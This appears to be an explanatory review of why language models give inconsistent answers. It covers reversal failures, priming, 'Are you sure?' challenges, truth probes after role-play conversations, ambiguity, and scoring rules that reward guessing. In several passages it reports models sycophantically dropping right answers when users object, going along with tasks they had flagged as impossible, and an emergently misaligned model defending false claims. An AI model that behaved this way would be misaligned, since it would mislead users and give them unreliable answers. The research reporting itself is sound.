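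Very small or old models can fail even then. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) prompted GPT-2 with sentences about fathers and sons, followed by the beginning of the reversed statement. GPT-2 strongly preferred the wrong name, while the larger Mistral-7B largely avoided this error.

Word order is one possible cause of the failure. Another is that the model hasn't learned that "father" and "son" describe the same relation from opposite ends. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) describes a way to tell these causes apart. If a model is trained on "A is the father of B", the question "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation with the names in reverse order, while "Who is the son of A?" keeps the names in order but requires the inverse relation. Both causes could affect the celebrity test, but the invented facts use "is" in either direction,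 so word order alone seems to be enough to cause the failure.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that some sentences can't be validly reversed. A seahorse is a fish, but a fish isn't necessarily a seahorse. The invented descriptions avoid this problem because each was meant to fit only one person.

### Can different training remove the curse?

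If the cause is that the network never has to predict the name that comes first from the words that follow it, training it to do so should help. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) tested this in two ways in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. They trained one kind of model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a sentence, using the words on both sides. They trained another to predict the next token as usual, but preceded the full sentence with a copy that had some words hidden. When the copy hid the name that comes first, the model had to predict that name with the description already in its context.

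| Facts | Filling in hidden words | Next-token training with a masked copy | Either method, first name never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The figures show how often the models answered reversed questions correctly. Ordinary next-token training still scored close to zero. The last column supports the explanation, because both methods failed completely when training never required the first name as an answer.

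The researchers then looked for signs that the successful models had stored one fact usable in both directions. They compared each model's activity just before it answered the forward question and just before it answered the reversed one. The two remained very different, and a simple probe found nothing distinctive about the relation between them. In the models trained with a masked copy, a fact was no easier to link to its own reversal than to an unrelated fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries.

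This is good evidence against a single entry, but it isn't conclusive. The network is about to write a different name in each case, so its activity should differ somewhat even if both answers draw on the same stored fact. The researchers also acknowledge that the probe could detect only linear relations. The models were small, with at most four billion parameters.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) kept ordinary next-token prediction and changed only the training data. Their one-billion-parameter model answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none when it was trained only on the forward facts. They also proved that a single-layer network can overcome the reversal curse with their method. The curse is therefore not an inherent limit of models that read from left to right.

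The effect is now much weaker in leading models, at least for facts from Wikipedia. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of facts when the question ran in the original direction and 74 per cent when it was reversed. Twelve of the 13 models they tested did worse on reversed questions. But when the models were given several answers to choose from, reversed questions were no harder, and nine of the models found them easier. The researchers conclude that the models have the association in both directions but have trouble recalling it in one.

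The multiple-choice result has another possible explanation. The options include the missing name, so a model that has stored only "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" can check each person on the list to see whether their mother matches. It would choose correctly without having stored anything under the mother's name. So the result shows that models can use what they have learned to recognise the answer, but not that they have stored the fact in both directions.

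### Asking for the date instead of the event

A dated fact can also be tested with two questions, one that gives the year and asks what happened, and one that names the event and asks for the year. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Walat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model correctly answers that the physicist Yoichiro Nambu received the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2008, but replies "He never did" when asked when Nambu received it.

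The researchers tested six models on 10,000 facts about people from the database Wikidata. The table gives three of the results.

| Model | Right when given the date | Right in both directions | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 31.4% | 16.5% | 47% |
| Command R+ | 22.4% | 10.2% | 55% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 12.1% | 3.9% | 68% |

The other three models lost between 56 and 62 per cent. Some of these losses may come from the grading. Walat and colleagues used another language model to grade these answers, and in a separate test they found that this method handled different date formats poorly. They wrote their own program to grade that test but not this one.

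The answer may also be easier to guess when the question includes the date. A model that knows only that Nambu was an eminent physicist could reasonably answer "Nobel Prize in Physics" whatever the year. In another of the study's tests, the researchers removed the year from news-archive questions that models had answered correctly, and the models still got more than half of them right. Many correct answers to dated questions may therefore not depend on the date, and a model that fails the reversed question may never have learned when the event happened. The reply "He never did," however, contradicts the first answer instead of just leaving out the date.

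In another test from the same study, a model needs the dates of two events to put them in order. GPT-4 gave the right year for 77 per cent of historical events. It ordered pairs of events correctly 70.1 per cent of the time when they were ten years apart and 86.6 per cent when they were a century apart. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. With a gap of a century, GPT-4 could have got both dates wrong by decades and still put the events in the right order, so unless many of its wrong dates were very far out, it evidently did not always use the dates it could give. GPT-4 is now an old model, and writing out both dates before answering would probably have helped it. The results for some other models are identical at gaps of one, ten and a hundred years, which looks like an error in the table.

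### People also recall better in one direction

Most people recite the alphabet more slowly backwards than forwards. Berglund and colleagues cite several psychological experiments that found backward recall harder, but they know of no human effect as stark as the models' complete failure in their own experiment. The comparison is also loose, because reciting a list backwards is a longer task than swapping the two halves of one fact. Vocabulary may be a closer parallel. A learner of French may understand a word on the page but be unable to produce it when speaking, yet could often pick it out from a short list, much as the models did with multiple-choice questions.

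People can also fail to carry an ability from one problem to another that seems to need the same knowledge. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in a short problem about an everyday situation could raise or lower the accuracy of both people and language models. People's accuracy was moderately consistent when they saw the same problems again, with a correlation of 0.60, so carelessness alone doesn't explain their mistakes. Different models also tended to fail on the same problems, so these failures are not quirks of one company's training.

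## Answers that change with the conversation before them

The follow-up post on mammoths also describes a case where ChatGPT's answer changed although the question stayed the same. Asked to say in one word whether an ancient Roman seeking help with fertility and motherhood should turn to Apollo, Vulcan, Ceres, Cupid or Venus, ChatGPT answered "Ceres". When the same question came after a few sentences in which the user claimed to work for NASA on missions to Earth's "twin" and to like the second planet from the sun best, ChatGPT answered "Venus" in every trial.

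Psychologists call this priming: meeting one idea makes related ideas come to mind more easily. The added sentences say nothing about Roman religion, so they give no reason to prefer one goddess to another. They don't contain the word "Venus" either, so ChatGPT can't just have copied it, as it may have copied the bank balance that matched an old height of Mount Bartle Frere. Venus was probably a close second from the start, because Romans also linked her with fertility and motherhood, and then a small push would be enough. The author admits that a person with the planet in mind might make the same slip. (The castle remark that Wu and colleagues put before a sum tests for the same kind of effect on a larger scale.)

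ChatGPT also gave two different one-word answers to "Does God exist?". Both times, the user warned that a wrong answer would offend them. ChatGPT answered "No" when the user claimed to be Richard Dawkins, the well-known atheist, and "Yes" when the user mentioned enjoying KFC instead. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because people disagree about the right answer, and the warning encourages a chatbot to guess what the user wants to hear, which is easy to do from Dawkins's name. There was also no test without either remark, so we can't tell whether mentioning KFC made any difference.

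### Asking "Are you sure?" nine times

Users can also challenge an answer after they receive it. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested this by asking models a multiple-choice question and then repeating "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" nine times, without giving any new information. The questions came from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects; MathQA, a set of mathematical word problems; Humanity's Last Exam, which is very difficult; and a set of opinion questions.

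The main models, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are small and now old. In a smaller test, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o received five challenges, each including a reworded version of the question. The table shows accuracy on the first answer, then the lowest accuracy on any later turn.

| Model and questions | "Think again" | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano, MathQA | 30.3% → 24.6% | 31.6% → 26.8% | 31.5% → 19.1% |
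| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MathQA | 40.7% → 30.1% | 41.4% → 36.4% | 41.0% → 29.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, MathQA, reworded | 81.6% → 72.5% | 81.2% → 71.5% | 80.4% → 50.0% |
| GPT-4o, MMLU, reworded | 88.6% → 86.1% | 88.8% → 86.3% | 89.5% → 84.1% |

Choosing the turn with the lowest accuracy exaggerates the falls a little, because accuracy also fluctuated between turns. But the challenges clearly had an effect, since Gemini's accuracy moved by no more than 2.8 points when the researchers only repeated the question. After being told enough times that it was wrong, GPT-4.1-nano did no better on MathQA than guessing among the five options.

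He and colleagues describe the switching as a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each step depends only on the present state. An answer is either right or wrong. Let *k* be the share of right answers that become wrong after a challenge, and *c* the share of wrong answers that become right. If accuracy is now *a*, then after the next challenge it is

a(1 − k) + (1 − a)c

Accuracy stops changing when equally many answers switch in each direction, which happens when it reaches

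c / (c + k)

Suppose *k* is 20 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, so that accuracy settles at 33 per cent. A model that starts at 60 per cent falls to 52 after one challenge, while a model that starts at 10 per cent rises to 17. The same switching rates can therefore lower accuracy on easy questions and raise it on hard ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4.1-nano's accuracy rose about 2 points from about 10 per cent. The researchers suspect that it was switching at random, since random guesses would improve such a low score.

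The chain matched the measured accuracies fairly well, but its long-run forecasts may be too low. When Gemini is challenged with "Are you sure?", the chain predicts that accuracy on MathQA will settle at 25.8 per cent, although the lowest figure in ten turns was 36.4. The chain treats every right answer as equally easy to overturn, but the answers that survive several challenges are probably the ones the chatbot is most confident in.

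### Yielding and reconsidering

A model may change its answer just because the user objects, or because it has worked through the question again and reached a different result. Reconsidering in this way should correct many more answers than it spoils.

*Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) found that the balance depends on how much a model is allowed to write. Lee challenged answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and the table shows the results for the small model Qwen3-4B on MMLU.

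| Longest reply allowed | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 tokens | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 points |
| 1,024 tokens | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 points |

The fall of 1.3 points could be due to chance, but the gain of 5.7 points is too large to be. Lee points out that a challenge helps whenever accuracy starts below c / (c + k), the level at which the Markov chain settles. With long replies that level is 76 per cent, and Qwen3-4B started below it, at 66 per cent.

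The objection itself may explain little of the improvement. The model had to give its first answer without any written reasoning, so the long reply was its first chance to work the problem out. Asking it to explain its answer at the same length, without objecting, would show how much the objection adds, but Lee doesn't report such a test.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, compared each reply to an objection with a reply to the same conversation without the objection. In one of their tasks, models followed a small program that updates two counters each round, and had to say whether one counter finished above a certain number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed its calculations in 15 per cent of replies when nobody objected, but in 70 to 91 per cent after four of the six polite objections. Between 85 and 94 per cent of the replies that showed calculations after those objections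 ended with the right answer.

Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched to the user's answer. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, it did so in 98 per cent of its replies without written calculations. It was also more likely to change a right answer than a wrong one. If Huang and Zhang had counted only changed answers, they would not have distinguished Sonnet's corrections from Haiku's switches to the user's answer.

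A bare objection achieves much less with trivia questions, whose answers usually can't be calculated. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the effect of objecting from the effect of supplying an answer. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, gave 81 trivia answers that were still wrong when the user asked again. Asking repeatedly until the fifth turn corrected two of them, while stating the right answer corrected 75 to 95 per cent, depending on the wording. But the model also abandoned many right answers when the user suggested plausible wrong ones, so it was following the user more than checking the fact.

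Pleasing the user may not be the main cause of this apparent sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models false claims attributed to various sources. The models adopted a claim far more often when it was attributed to a credible outside source than when it was attributed to the user. It also made little difference whether the user or only an independent grader would see the answer. The models seem to give too much weight to claims in their context, whoever makes them.

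Making a model less likely to accept users' suggestions also makes it more likely to reject correct ones. Claude Opus 5 accepted the user's suggestion 21 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 5 accepted it 78 per cent of the time. When the suggestion came from a trustworthy source, the figures were 27 per cent for Opus 5 and 98 per cent for Sonnet 5. Half of the suggestions were correct, so Opus 5 must have rejected many good corrections.

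Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, compared models with a standard for how far they *should* move. They asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then told it what another model of stated accuracy had answered. The standard is Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Suppose a model is 80 per cent sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time disagrees. The model's confidence should become

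(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.63

The model should become less sure but keep its answer. When Gemma could not see its own first answer, disagreement lowered its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should under Bayes' rule. In this example, a drop that large would leave its confidence at about 36 per cent and reverse the answer. Seeing its first answer made Gemma less likely to change it. Across all kinds of advice, it switched 13.1 per cent of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. A plain "Are you sure?" deserves less weight than the advice in the example, because people also ask it about right answers.

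### A direction that separates true from false

These experiments measure what models write. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens inside the network at the same time. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They presented each question once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the network's vector at the answer.

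They then trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones by giving true ones higher scores. The probe has a weight for each number in the vector and calculates the score the way the output layer scores a token. One can picture the weights as an arrow through the space of all possible vectors, with true answers towards its tip and false ones towards its tail. Researchers call this arrow a "direction" for truth.

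The margin for a question is the score of the true answer minus the score of the false one. In an invented example, the true answer to the question about sound, "No", scores +3 and the false answer, "Yes", scores −2, so the margin is 5. If the arrow stayed fixed but "No" later scored −1 and "Yes" scored +2, the margin would be −3, and the probe would classify the false answer as the true one.

The researchers first produced such a reversal with a children's game. The user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two sample exchanges demonstrated the game. Gemma's accuracy on general facts fell from 99.0 to 11.8 per cent. The model was following instructions, since the user had asked for wrong answers. A model that could no longer use the facts would still get about half of all yes-or-no questions right by chance, so getting about 88 per cent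 of them wrong requires using the right answers.

The margins reversed too. The probe had apparently learned to recognise the answer that was appropriate in the conversation, which outside games is normally the true one. Lampinen and colleagues therefore trained a new probe that also had to pick out the true answers on opposite day, and used it from then on.

### After a conversation about chakras

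Next, the researchers put two ready-made conversations into Gemma's context, as if it had taken part in them. In one, a chatbot discusses its own consciousness. In the other, it explains the spiritual power of chakras, the body's supposed energy centres, and eventually calls itself a god. The table shows how often Gemma then answered correctly.

| Questions about | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
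|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| What kind of system the model is | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Its consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

After the conversation about chakras, Gemma still answered general science questions correctly but got every question about chakras wrong. The new probe likewise classified true and false answers about general facts as it had before the conversation, but reversed the two for answers about the conversation's topic.

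A score of 0 per cent is as far from guessing as a perfect score. The model was reliably picking the wrong answer, as on opposite day, but this time nobody had asked it to. The figures for chakras are also easier to interpret than those for consciousness, where the researchers mark the model correct if it denies having experiences, a question many philosophers would call open. However, the set of questions about chakras may have been small, since 14 right answers out of 18 would give 77.8 per cent.

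### A change of belief or a part to play

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. When they used a script in which two chatbots argue about whether they are conscious, the margins swung back and forth as Gemma took each side in turn. A real change of mind would be unlikely to reverse with every message. Conversations written by other systems had about the same effect as one in which Gemma wrote its own replies, so Gemma didn't need to have come up with the strange claims itself. Openly fictional science-fiction stories in the context changed the margins much less.

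In another test, the user ended the chakras conversation by saying it had been an evaluation and asking for a review, and the scripted reply criticised the earlier answers. The margins for chakras then moved a good part of the way back, which also fits a change of role from guru to critic.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) complicate this explanation in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures such as Darwin, and tested false statements that were widely believed at the time, such as that light waves travel through an invisible "aether". A prompt was enough to make the model speak in character, but the scores from a truth probe hardly changed. If role-playing normally has little effect on these scores, it is not obvious why a conversation about chakras should reverse them.

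One possible reason is that Gemma's context contained a series of claims about chakras that appeared to be its own, while the prompts for Llama mainly described a person. This would also explain the weak effect of the stories. But the two studies used different models, questions and probes, so the comparison is rough. Testing the Darwin and chakra contexts on one model with one probe would be more informative.

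Some kinds of training had a larger effect than prompts. Sturgeon and colleagues used a scale on which 0 is the average score of false statements and 1 the average score of true ones. Training Llama on a historical figure's answers raised the score of that figure's false beliefs by only 0.05. When the researchers challenged such a claim with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", the model defended it 14 per cent of the time. They also tested a version of Llama with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly in general. In this version, the score of false statements denying or praising historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the model defended false claims 56 per cent of the time.

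It is also unclear how closely these probes track truth. Tran trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers and left it unchanged for the rest of the conversation. The probe's score rose when the model switched to a right answer, but also when the model kept a wrong one. The score seemed to follow whichever answer the model was keeping, although four of the other models tested didn't show this pattern reliably. Lampinen and colleagues likewise read their scores after the answer was in the context, and acknowledge that they can't show whether the representation helps cause the answer.

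If a belief is something a system carries from one situation to the next, Gemma's beliefs about chakras probably didn't change. The conversation didn't change the network's weights, so without it the model would go back to getting most of the questions right. A user who suspects that earlier messages have influenced an answer can therefore ask again in a new conversation. This won't help if the model has learned the wrong answer or never learned the right one. In a new chat, Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B the questions behind the 81 persistent trivia errors, and it got none right.

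## How far ambiguous training text explains the cases

The explanation based on ambiguous training text applies to more of the eight cases than any other proposed, though it fits some closely and others hardly at all.

### Five ways for the text to be ambiguous

The mammoth question draws attention to undated statements, which would be perfectly clear if the writer had added the year.

The notation 9.11 can be read according to several conventions. A model can learn them all from the surrounding text, but it has trouble when a question gives too little context to show which one applies.

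Outdated figures are a different problem, because the question about Mount Bartle Frere's height is clear but web pages give different heights. Putting a date on every page would help only a reader who knew that newer surveys replace older ones.

Popular false beliefs, such as the memory of a seahorse emoji, are ambiguous only in a loose sense. Adding a date or convention would not reconcile that memory with the Unicode list, so text that repeats it is wrong. OpenAI classes such errors as "garbage in, garbage out" and notes that post-training removes some common misconceptions.

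Writers also leave assumptions unsaid. Few people write that a car has to be at the car wash, while advice to walk short distances is presumably common. One consideration therefore appears in the text far more often than the other, which is different from the text containing two answers to one question.

Ambiguous text should leave a model undecided. The older model in *Exploring token probabilities in the OpenAI completion playground* fits this, since it gave both of the mountain's heights a substantial probability. GPT-4.1's answers in *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* don't fit, because the model was nearly certain of most of them. Undated text alone would more likely have split the probability between "yes" and "no". Either the other words in the question pointed strongly to one reading, or post-training made the model more certain than the text warranted. The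 second explanation is plausible because OpenAI reproduces a test in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after later training.

Even the odds learned in pretraining may be unreliable. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) reports that the more ambiguous the next token is, the harder it is for a network to learn, and attributes this to the network's design. A model may therefore learn that two heights appear in its training text without learning how common each one is.

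### Naming the intended reading

One can test whether ambiguity caused an error by adding words to the question that state the intended reading, then asking it again. If the chatbot now answers correctly, ambiguity was at least part of the cause; otherwise, the error has another cause.

Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, require that the words added to an ambiguous question leave it with only one right answer, and that this answer also be valid for the original question. Their example is "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film, so adding the year meets both conditions. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" also has only one answer, but that answer is not valid for the original question.

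The test works on people. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, showed nine people pairs of sentences and asked whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. When a sentence was ambiguous, their agreement scored 0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the researchers rewrote the sentence to make one reading explicit, the score rose to 0.67.

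In one of the pairs, it is March and a couple plan to hold their wedding "next December". Of nine people, three thought this implied a wedding next year, four thought it contradicted that, and two thought it did neither. All nine agreed once the sentence said "December next year" or "the coming December" instead.

The test can mislead in both directions. An added clause may supply a step the model should have taken by itself, improving the answer even though the model hadn't misread the question. A model may also fail to use the added words. For example, stating the current year in a system prompt often left a model's verb tenses unchanged, so an error that remains after a date is added may still have come from a missing date.

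| Case | Form of ambiguity | What repairs the answer | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoths in December | undated statements | probably a year in the question or today's date in the context | weak, because nobody varied the date alone |
| 9.9 and 9.11 | one notation with several conventions | a different layout; switching off neurons linked to Bible verses | good for up to half of one small model's errors |
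| Seahorse emoji | a popular false belief, possibly | correct information about Unicode | fairly good for the wrong emoji, weak for the "yes" |
| Facts that change | superseded figures, undated statements | usually the year; a web search for recent facts | good that models learn both old and new answers |
| Car wash | an unsaid assumption, as a small part of the cause | stating the requirement; writing down the goal first | good that distance outweighs the goal |
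| Reworded questions | mostly none, apart from faulty paraphrases | often, reasoning before the answer | good that answers change, mixed on why |
| One fact in two tasks | none | putting the fact in the context; training in both directions | strong for invented facts |
| Earlier conversation | none needed | a new conversation | strong that context matters, weak on how |

Ambiguous training text seems to help explain the answers to the mammoth question. Claude gave ordinary answers in an app that supplied the date, and some odd ones without a system prompt. But ChatGPT also answered correctly when asked about "mainland mammoths", a phrase that doesn't clarify which December was meant, so associations with particular words must have played a part as well.

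The various uses of the notation explain some of the errors with 9.11, and trouble with the digits after the point explains others. Some chatbots corrected their answers when asked specifically about numerical value, but some also did so when simply challenged. A version of GPT-5 still failed on equations in which the numbers could only be decimals.

For facts that change over time, naming the year usually moves a model's answer in the right direction, though the model still doesn't separate periods sharply. A direct test on Mount Bartle Frere would be to ask a model for its height according to the 2016 survey. This kind of test doesn't apply to the seahorse question, which has only one reading.

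Ambiguity mostly fails to explain the wrong answers to the car wash question. Only the car's location is unclear, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 still mostly recommended walking when Jo's system prompt supplied it. Stating the requirement itself works much better. In the paired questions by Li and colleagues, stating the requirement rather than adding an irrelevant clause raised accuracy by 16 percentage points for Llama 4 Scout, 12 for GPT-OSS-120B and 11 for Qwen3-32B, but by no more than 7 for the other seven models. The three that gained most were also among those that had missed the requirement most often. This is what one would expect from supplying a missing step, and it gives no sign that the models had interpreted the question as describing a different situation.

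Rewording a question should not change its meaning, so again there is usually no second reading that would explain a changed answer. The rarity of some facts in the training text better explains many of the changed answers to obscure questions. According to OpenAI's analysis, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model, before any further training, should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Its answer to a question about such a rare fact is close to a guess, and any rewording may produce a different guess.

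Some apparent inconsistency may still be legitimate, because two different answers to an ambiguous question may both be right. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) drew 1,000 questions at random from a collection based on real search queries, and 575 were labeled "ambiguous". On average, each of those split into more than four specific questions.

### What ambiguity leaves over

The question about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son has one meaning, so ambiguity can't explain why models store some facts in only one direction. The lack of a seahorse token also has nothing to do with ambiguity.

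Prominent cues account for most of the car wash failures. The four headings that Jo added usually corrected the answer, even though they gave no information about where the car was. That would be surprising if the failures came only from uncertainty about the situation.

Models also go along with requests that they have recognised as faulty. Wu, Xue and colleagues counted how often a model pointed out that a task was impossible and then did it anyway. GLM-5.1 did this in 44.0 per cent of its replies and properly refused in only 27.1 per cent. Claude Opus 4.7, which did best in the test overall, went along in 13.5 per cent. Clearer wording could hardly have helped in these cases, because the model had already identified the problem. It could hardly help either when a chatbot abandons a right answer because a user objects, since the objection doesn't change what the question means.

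Ambiguity is therefore a likely main cause for the December questions and for facts that change, and a partial cause for 9.11. In the other five cases it is minor, doubtful or absent.

### The reward for guessing

When a question does have two readings, a chatbot could ask which one the user means. OpenAI's explanation for why chatbots guess instead starts with how developers test them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer, "I don't know" or a request for clarification.

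Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 30 per cent confident in an answer can expect 0.3 points if it gives that answer and 0 if it admits ignorance. Guessing is better at any confidence above zero, so training a model to do well on such tests trains it to guess.

OpenAI proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and deducting points for errors to match. If the required confidence is *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with confidence *p* can then expect

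*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. For the answer held with 30 per cent confidence, this gives:

| Required confidence | Points lost for an error | Expected score if it answers | Score for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | +0.30 | 0 |
| 20% | 0.25 | +0.13 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.40 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −1.80 | 0 |

(OpenAI's paper gives the penalty for 75 per cent as 2, but its formula makes it 3.)

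OpenAI looked at ten widely used tests. Nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but might still rank that answer below a fair one containing false details.

The same arithmetic discourages a model from asking for clarification. If a question has two equally likely readings and the grader accepts only one, picking a reading scores half a point on average, while replying "Which year do you mean?" scores nothing. When a test allows only one reply, the model can't use the answer to its question.

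This goes a little further than OpenAI's argument, which deliberately leaves such cases out. In its example, a user who means landlines asks about phones and gets an answer about mobile phones. This isn't an error under OpenAI's definition, which depends only on the question and the reply. OpenAI also bases its argument on incentives and doesn't train two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. That experiment would show how much the scoring matters, especially if the researchers also counted requests for clarification.

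### Do models notice, and do they ask?

A model can't ask about an ambiguity it doesn't detect, and in 2023 even the best models detected little. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to write out the possible meanings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted 32 per cent of its answers, compared with 90 per cent of the meanings written by linguists. GPT-4 also contradicted itself on 76 per cent of the pairs of meanings tested, agreeing that the sentence could have either meaning, that it could have only the first, and that it could have only the second.

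*Trick or Neat* (2025) found that most models still struggled to identify ambiguous sentences, although simple probes could reliably detect the ambiguity from the models' internal activity. Other probes had similarly recovered the larger of two numbers.

Su and Cardie tested whether ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, could recognise ambiguous questions and whether they would ask for clarification. Most of the models correctly identified 60 to 80 per cent of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each was ambiguous. But when they were given a question to answer, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so in only about 5 per cent of cases. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made them ask even less.

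Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but don't show it in their behaviour. The models do fail to show it, but they are also worse at recognising it than they appear. Many of them also called clear questions ambiguous, and a model that called every question ambiguous would score 100 per cent on the ambiguous ones. GPT-4 had the opposite bias and identified only 15 to 27 per cent of the ambiguous questions.

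Newer models ask for clarification more often when asking is easy. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing information and a tool for asking the user questions. Across 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. Such large differences between companies' models suggest that asking depends heavily on how developers train a model. When GPT-5.2 asked, it was on average 43 per cent of the way through the task and may already have done a good deal of work based on a wrong assumption.

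Programs that search the web and write long reports behave more like the models in Su and Cardie's tests. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) removed details such as the period, the place or a technical term from research questions and gave them to three such systems, one of them based on GPT-5.4. All three usually continued without any sign of detecting the omission. When they did detect it, they mostly stated an assumption and continued. The reports covered less of what was needed to answer the original questions, but their citations were as accurate as before, so checking the citations would not reveal the missing content.

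Wen and colleagues think the systems fill the gaps with what they learned in training, much as GPT-4.1 seems to supply 1941 when given "7 December". Their evidence is that fewer of the words in the systems' searches came from the user's question and more had no visible source. Part of this change would happen anyway, though, because a question with fewer specific words leaves fewer to reuse.

If a model has learned only about the 2016 *Jungle Book* film, it has just one answer to the question about the snake, and so no reason to ask for clarification. Tang and colleagues call the number of valid answers a model has learned its "model ambiguity", as opposed to the "world ambiguity" of the question itself. To estimate model ambiguity, they have the model list possible answers, write a more specific question for each one, and answer those questions afresh. They count an answer only if the model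 reliably gives it again. The model should decline to answer if no answers pass this test, give the answer if one does, and ask for clarification if several do.

This procedure generally led to better choices than explaining the same rule to the model and letting it decide. But it can't detect a mistake that a model makes every time, so it would miss a consistent claim that a seahorse emoji exists. Limited knowledge doesn't explain the December answers either. GPT-4.1 has surely learned both that mammoths lived through many Decembers and that they are extinct, so it had two possible answers and could have replied with a clarifying question.

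### People learn from ambiguous language too

One objection to this explanation is that people read the same undated, inconsistent text but rarely say that mammoths were alive in December. The follow-up LessWrong post, *why does chatgpt think mammoths were alive in december*, starts from the same puzzle.

People don't always find it easy. The nine readers split three ways over "next December", and more than a quarter of those who answered the car wash question chose to walk. Liu and colleagues picked their sentences for being ambiguous, so the split shows that people can disagree but not how often they do. When the researchers listed the possible meanings, on average 93.7 per cent of the readers accepted all the valid ones. People who had settled on one reading could therefore usually see the other, but GPT-4 could not do so without contradicting itself.

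People also have information beyond the text. They hear "December" from someone they can see, in a year they know, and they can ask if they are unsure.

This answers only part of the objection. Models learn a fairly accurate sense of the present from their training text, and GPT-4o usually interpreted "December" as a person would, although its training text was presumably no more clearly dated than GPT-4.1's. Missing dates make the mistake possible, but something else, probably in post-training or the form of the question, determines whether a particular model makes it.

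## Do these failures show that chatbots lack a model of the world?

Some researchers take contradictory answers as evidence that chatbots don't understand the world. The marketing professor Mesut Cicek and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether research supported each of 719 hypotheses from business journals. They asked each question ten times in identical words, and ChatGPT was consistent in only about 73 per cent of cases. SciTechDaily quotes Cicek as saying that current AI tools "just memorize" and "don't understand what they're talking about".

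The argument behind such conclusions can be set out in four steps:

1. A system with a model of the world answers factual questions from that model.
2. Answers that come from one model agree with each other across wordings and contexts.
3. Chatbots' answers often do not agree.
4. Therefore, chatbots have no model of the world.

Cicek's test only weakly supports this argument, because ChatGPT may not have known how most of the studies turned out. It recognised only 16.4 per cent of the false hypotheses, yet overall it was right 76.5 per cent of the time in 2024 and 80 per cent in 2025. Those figures are only possible if at least 70 per cent of the hypotheses were true, so answering "true" every time would have been right nearly as often.

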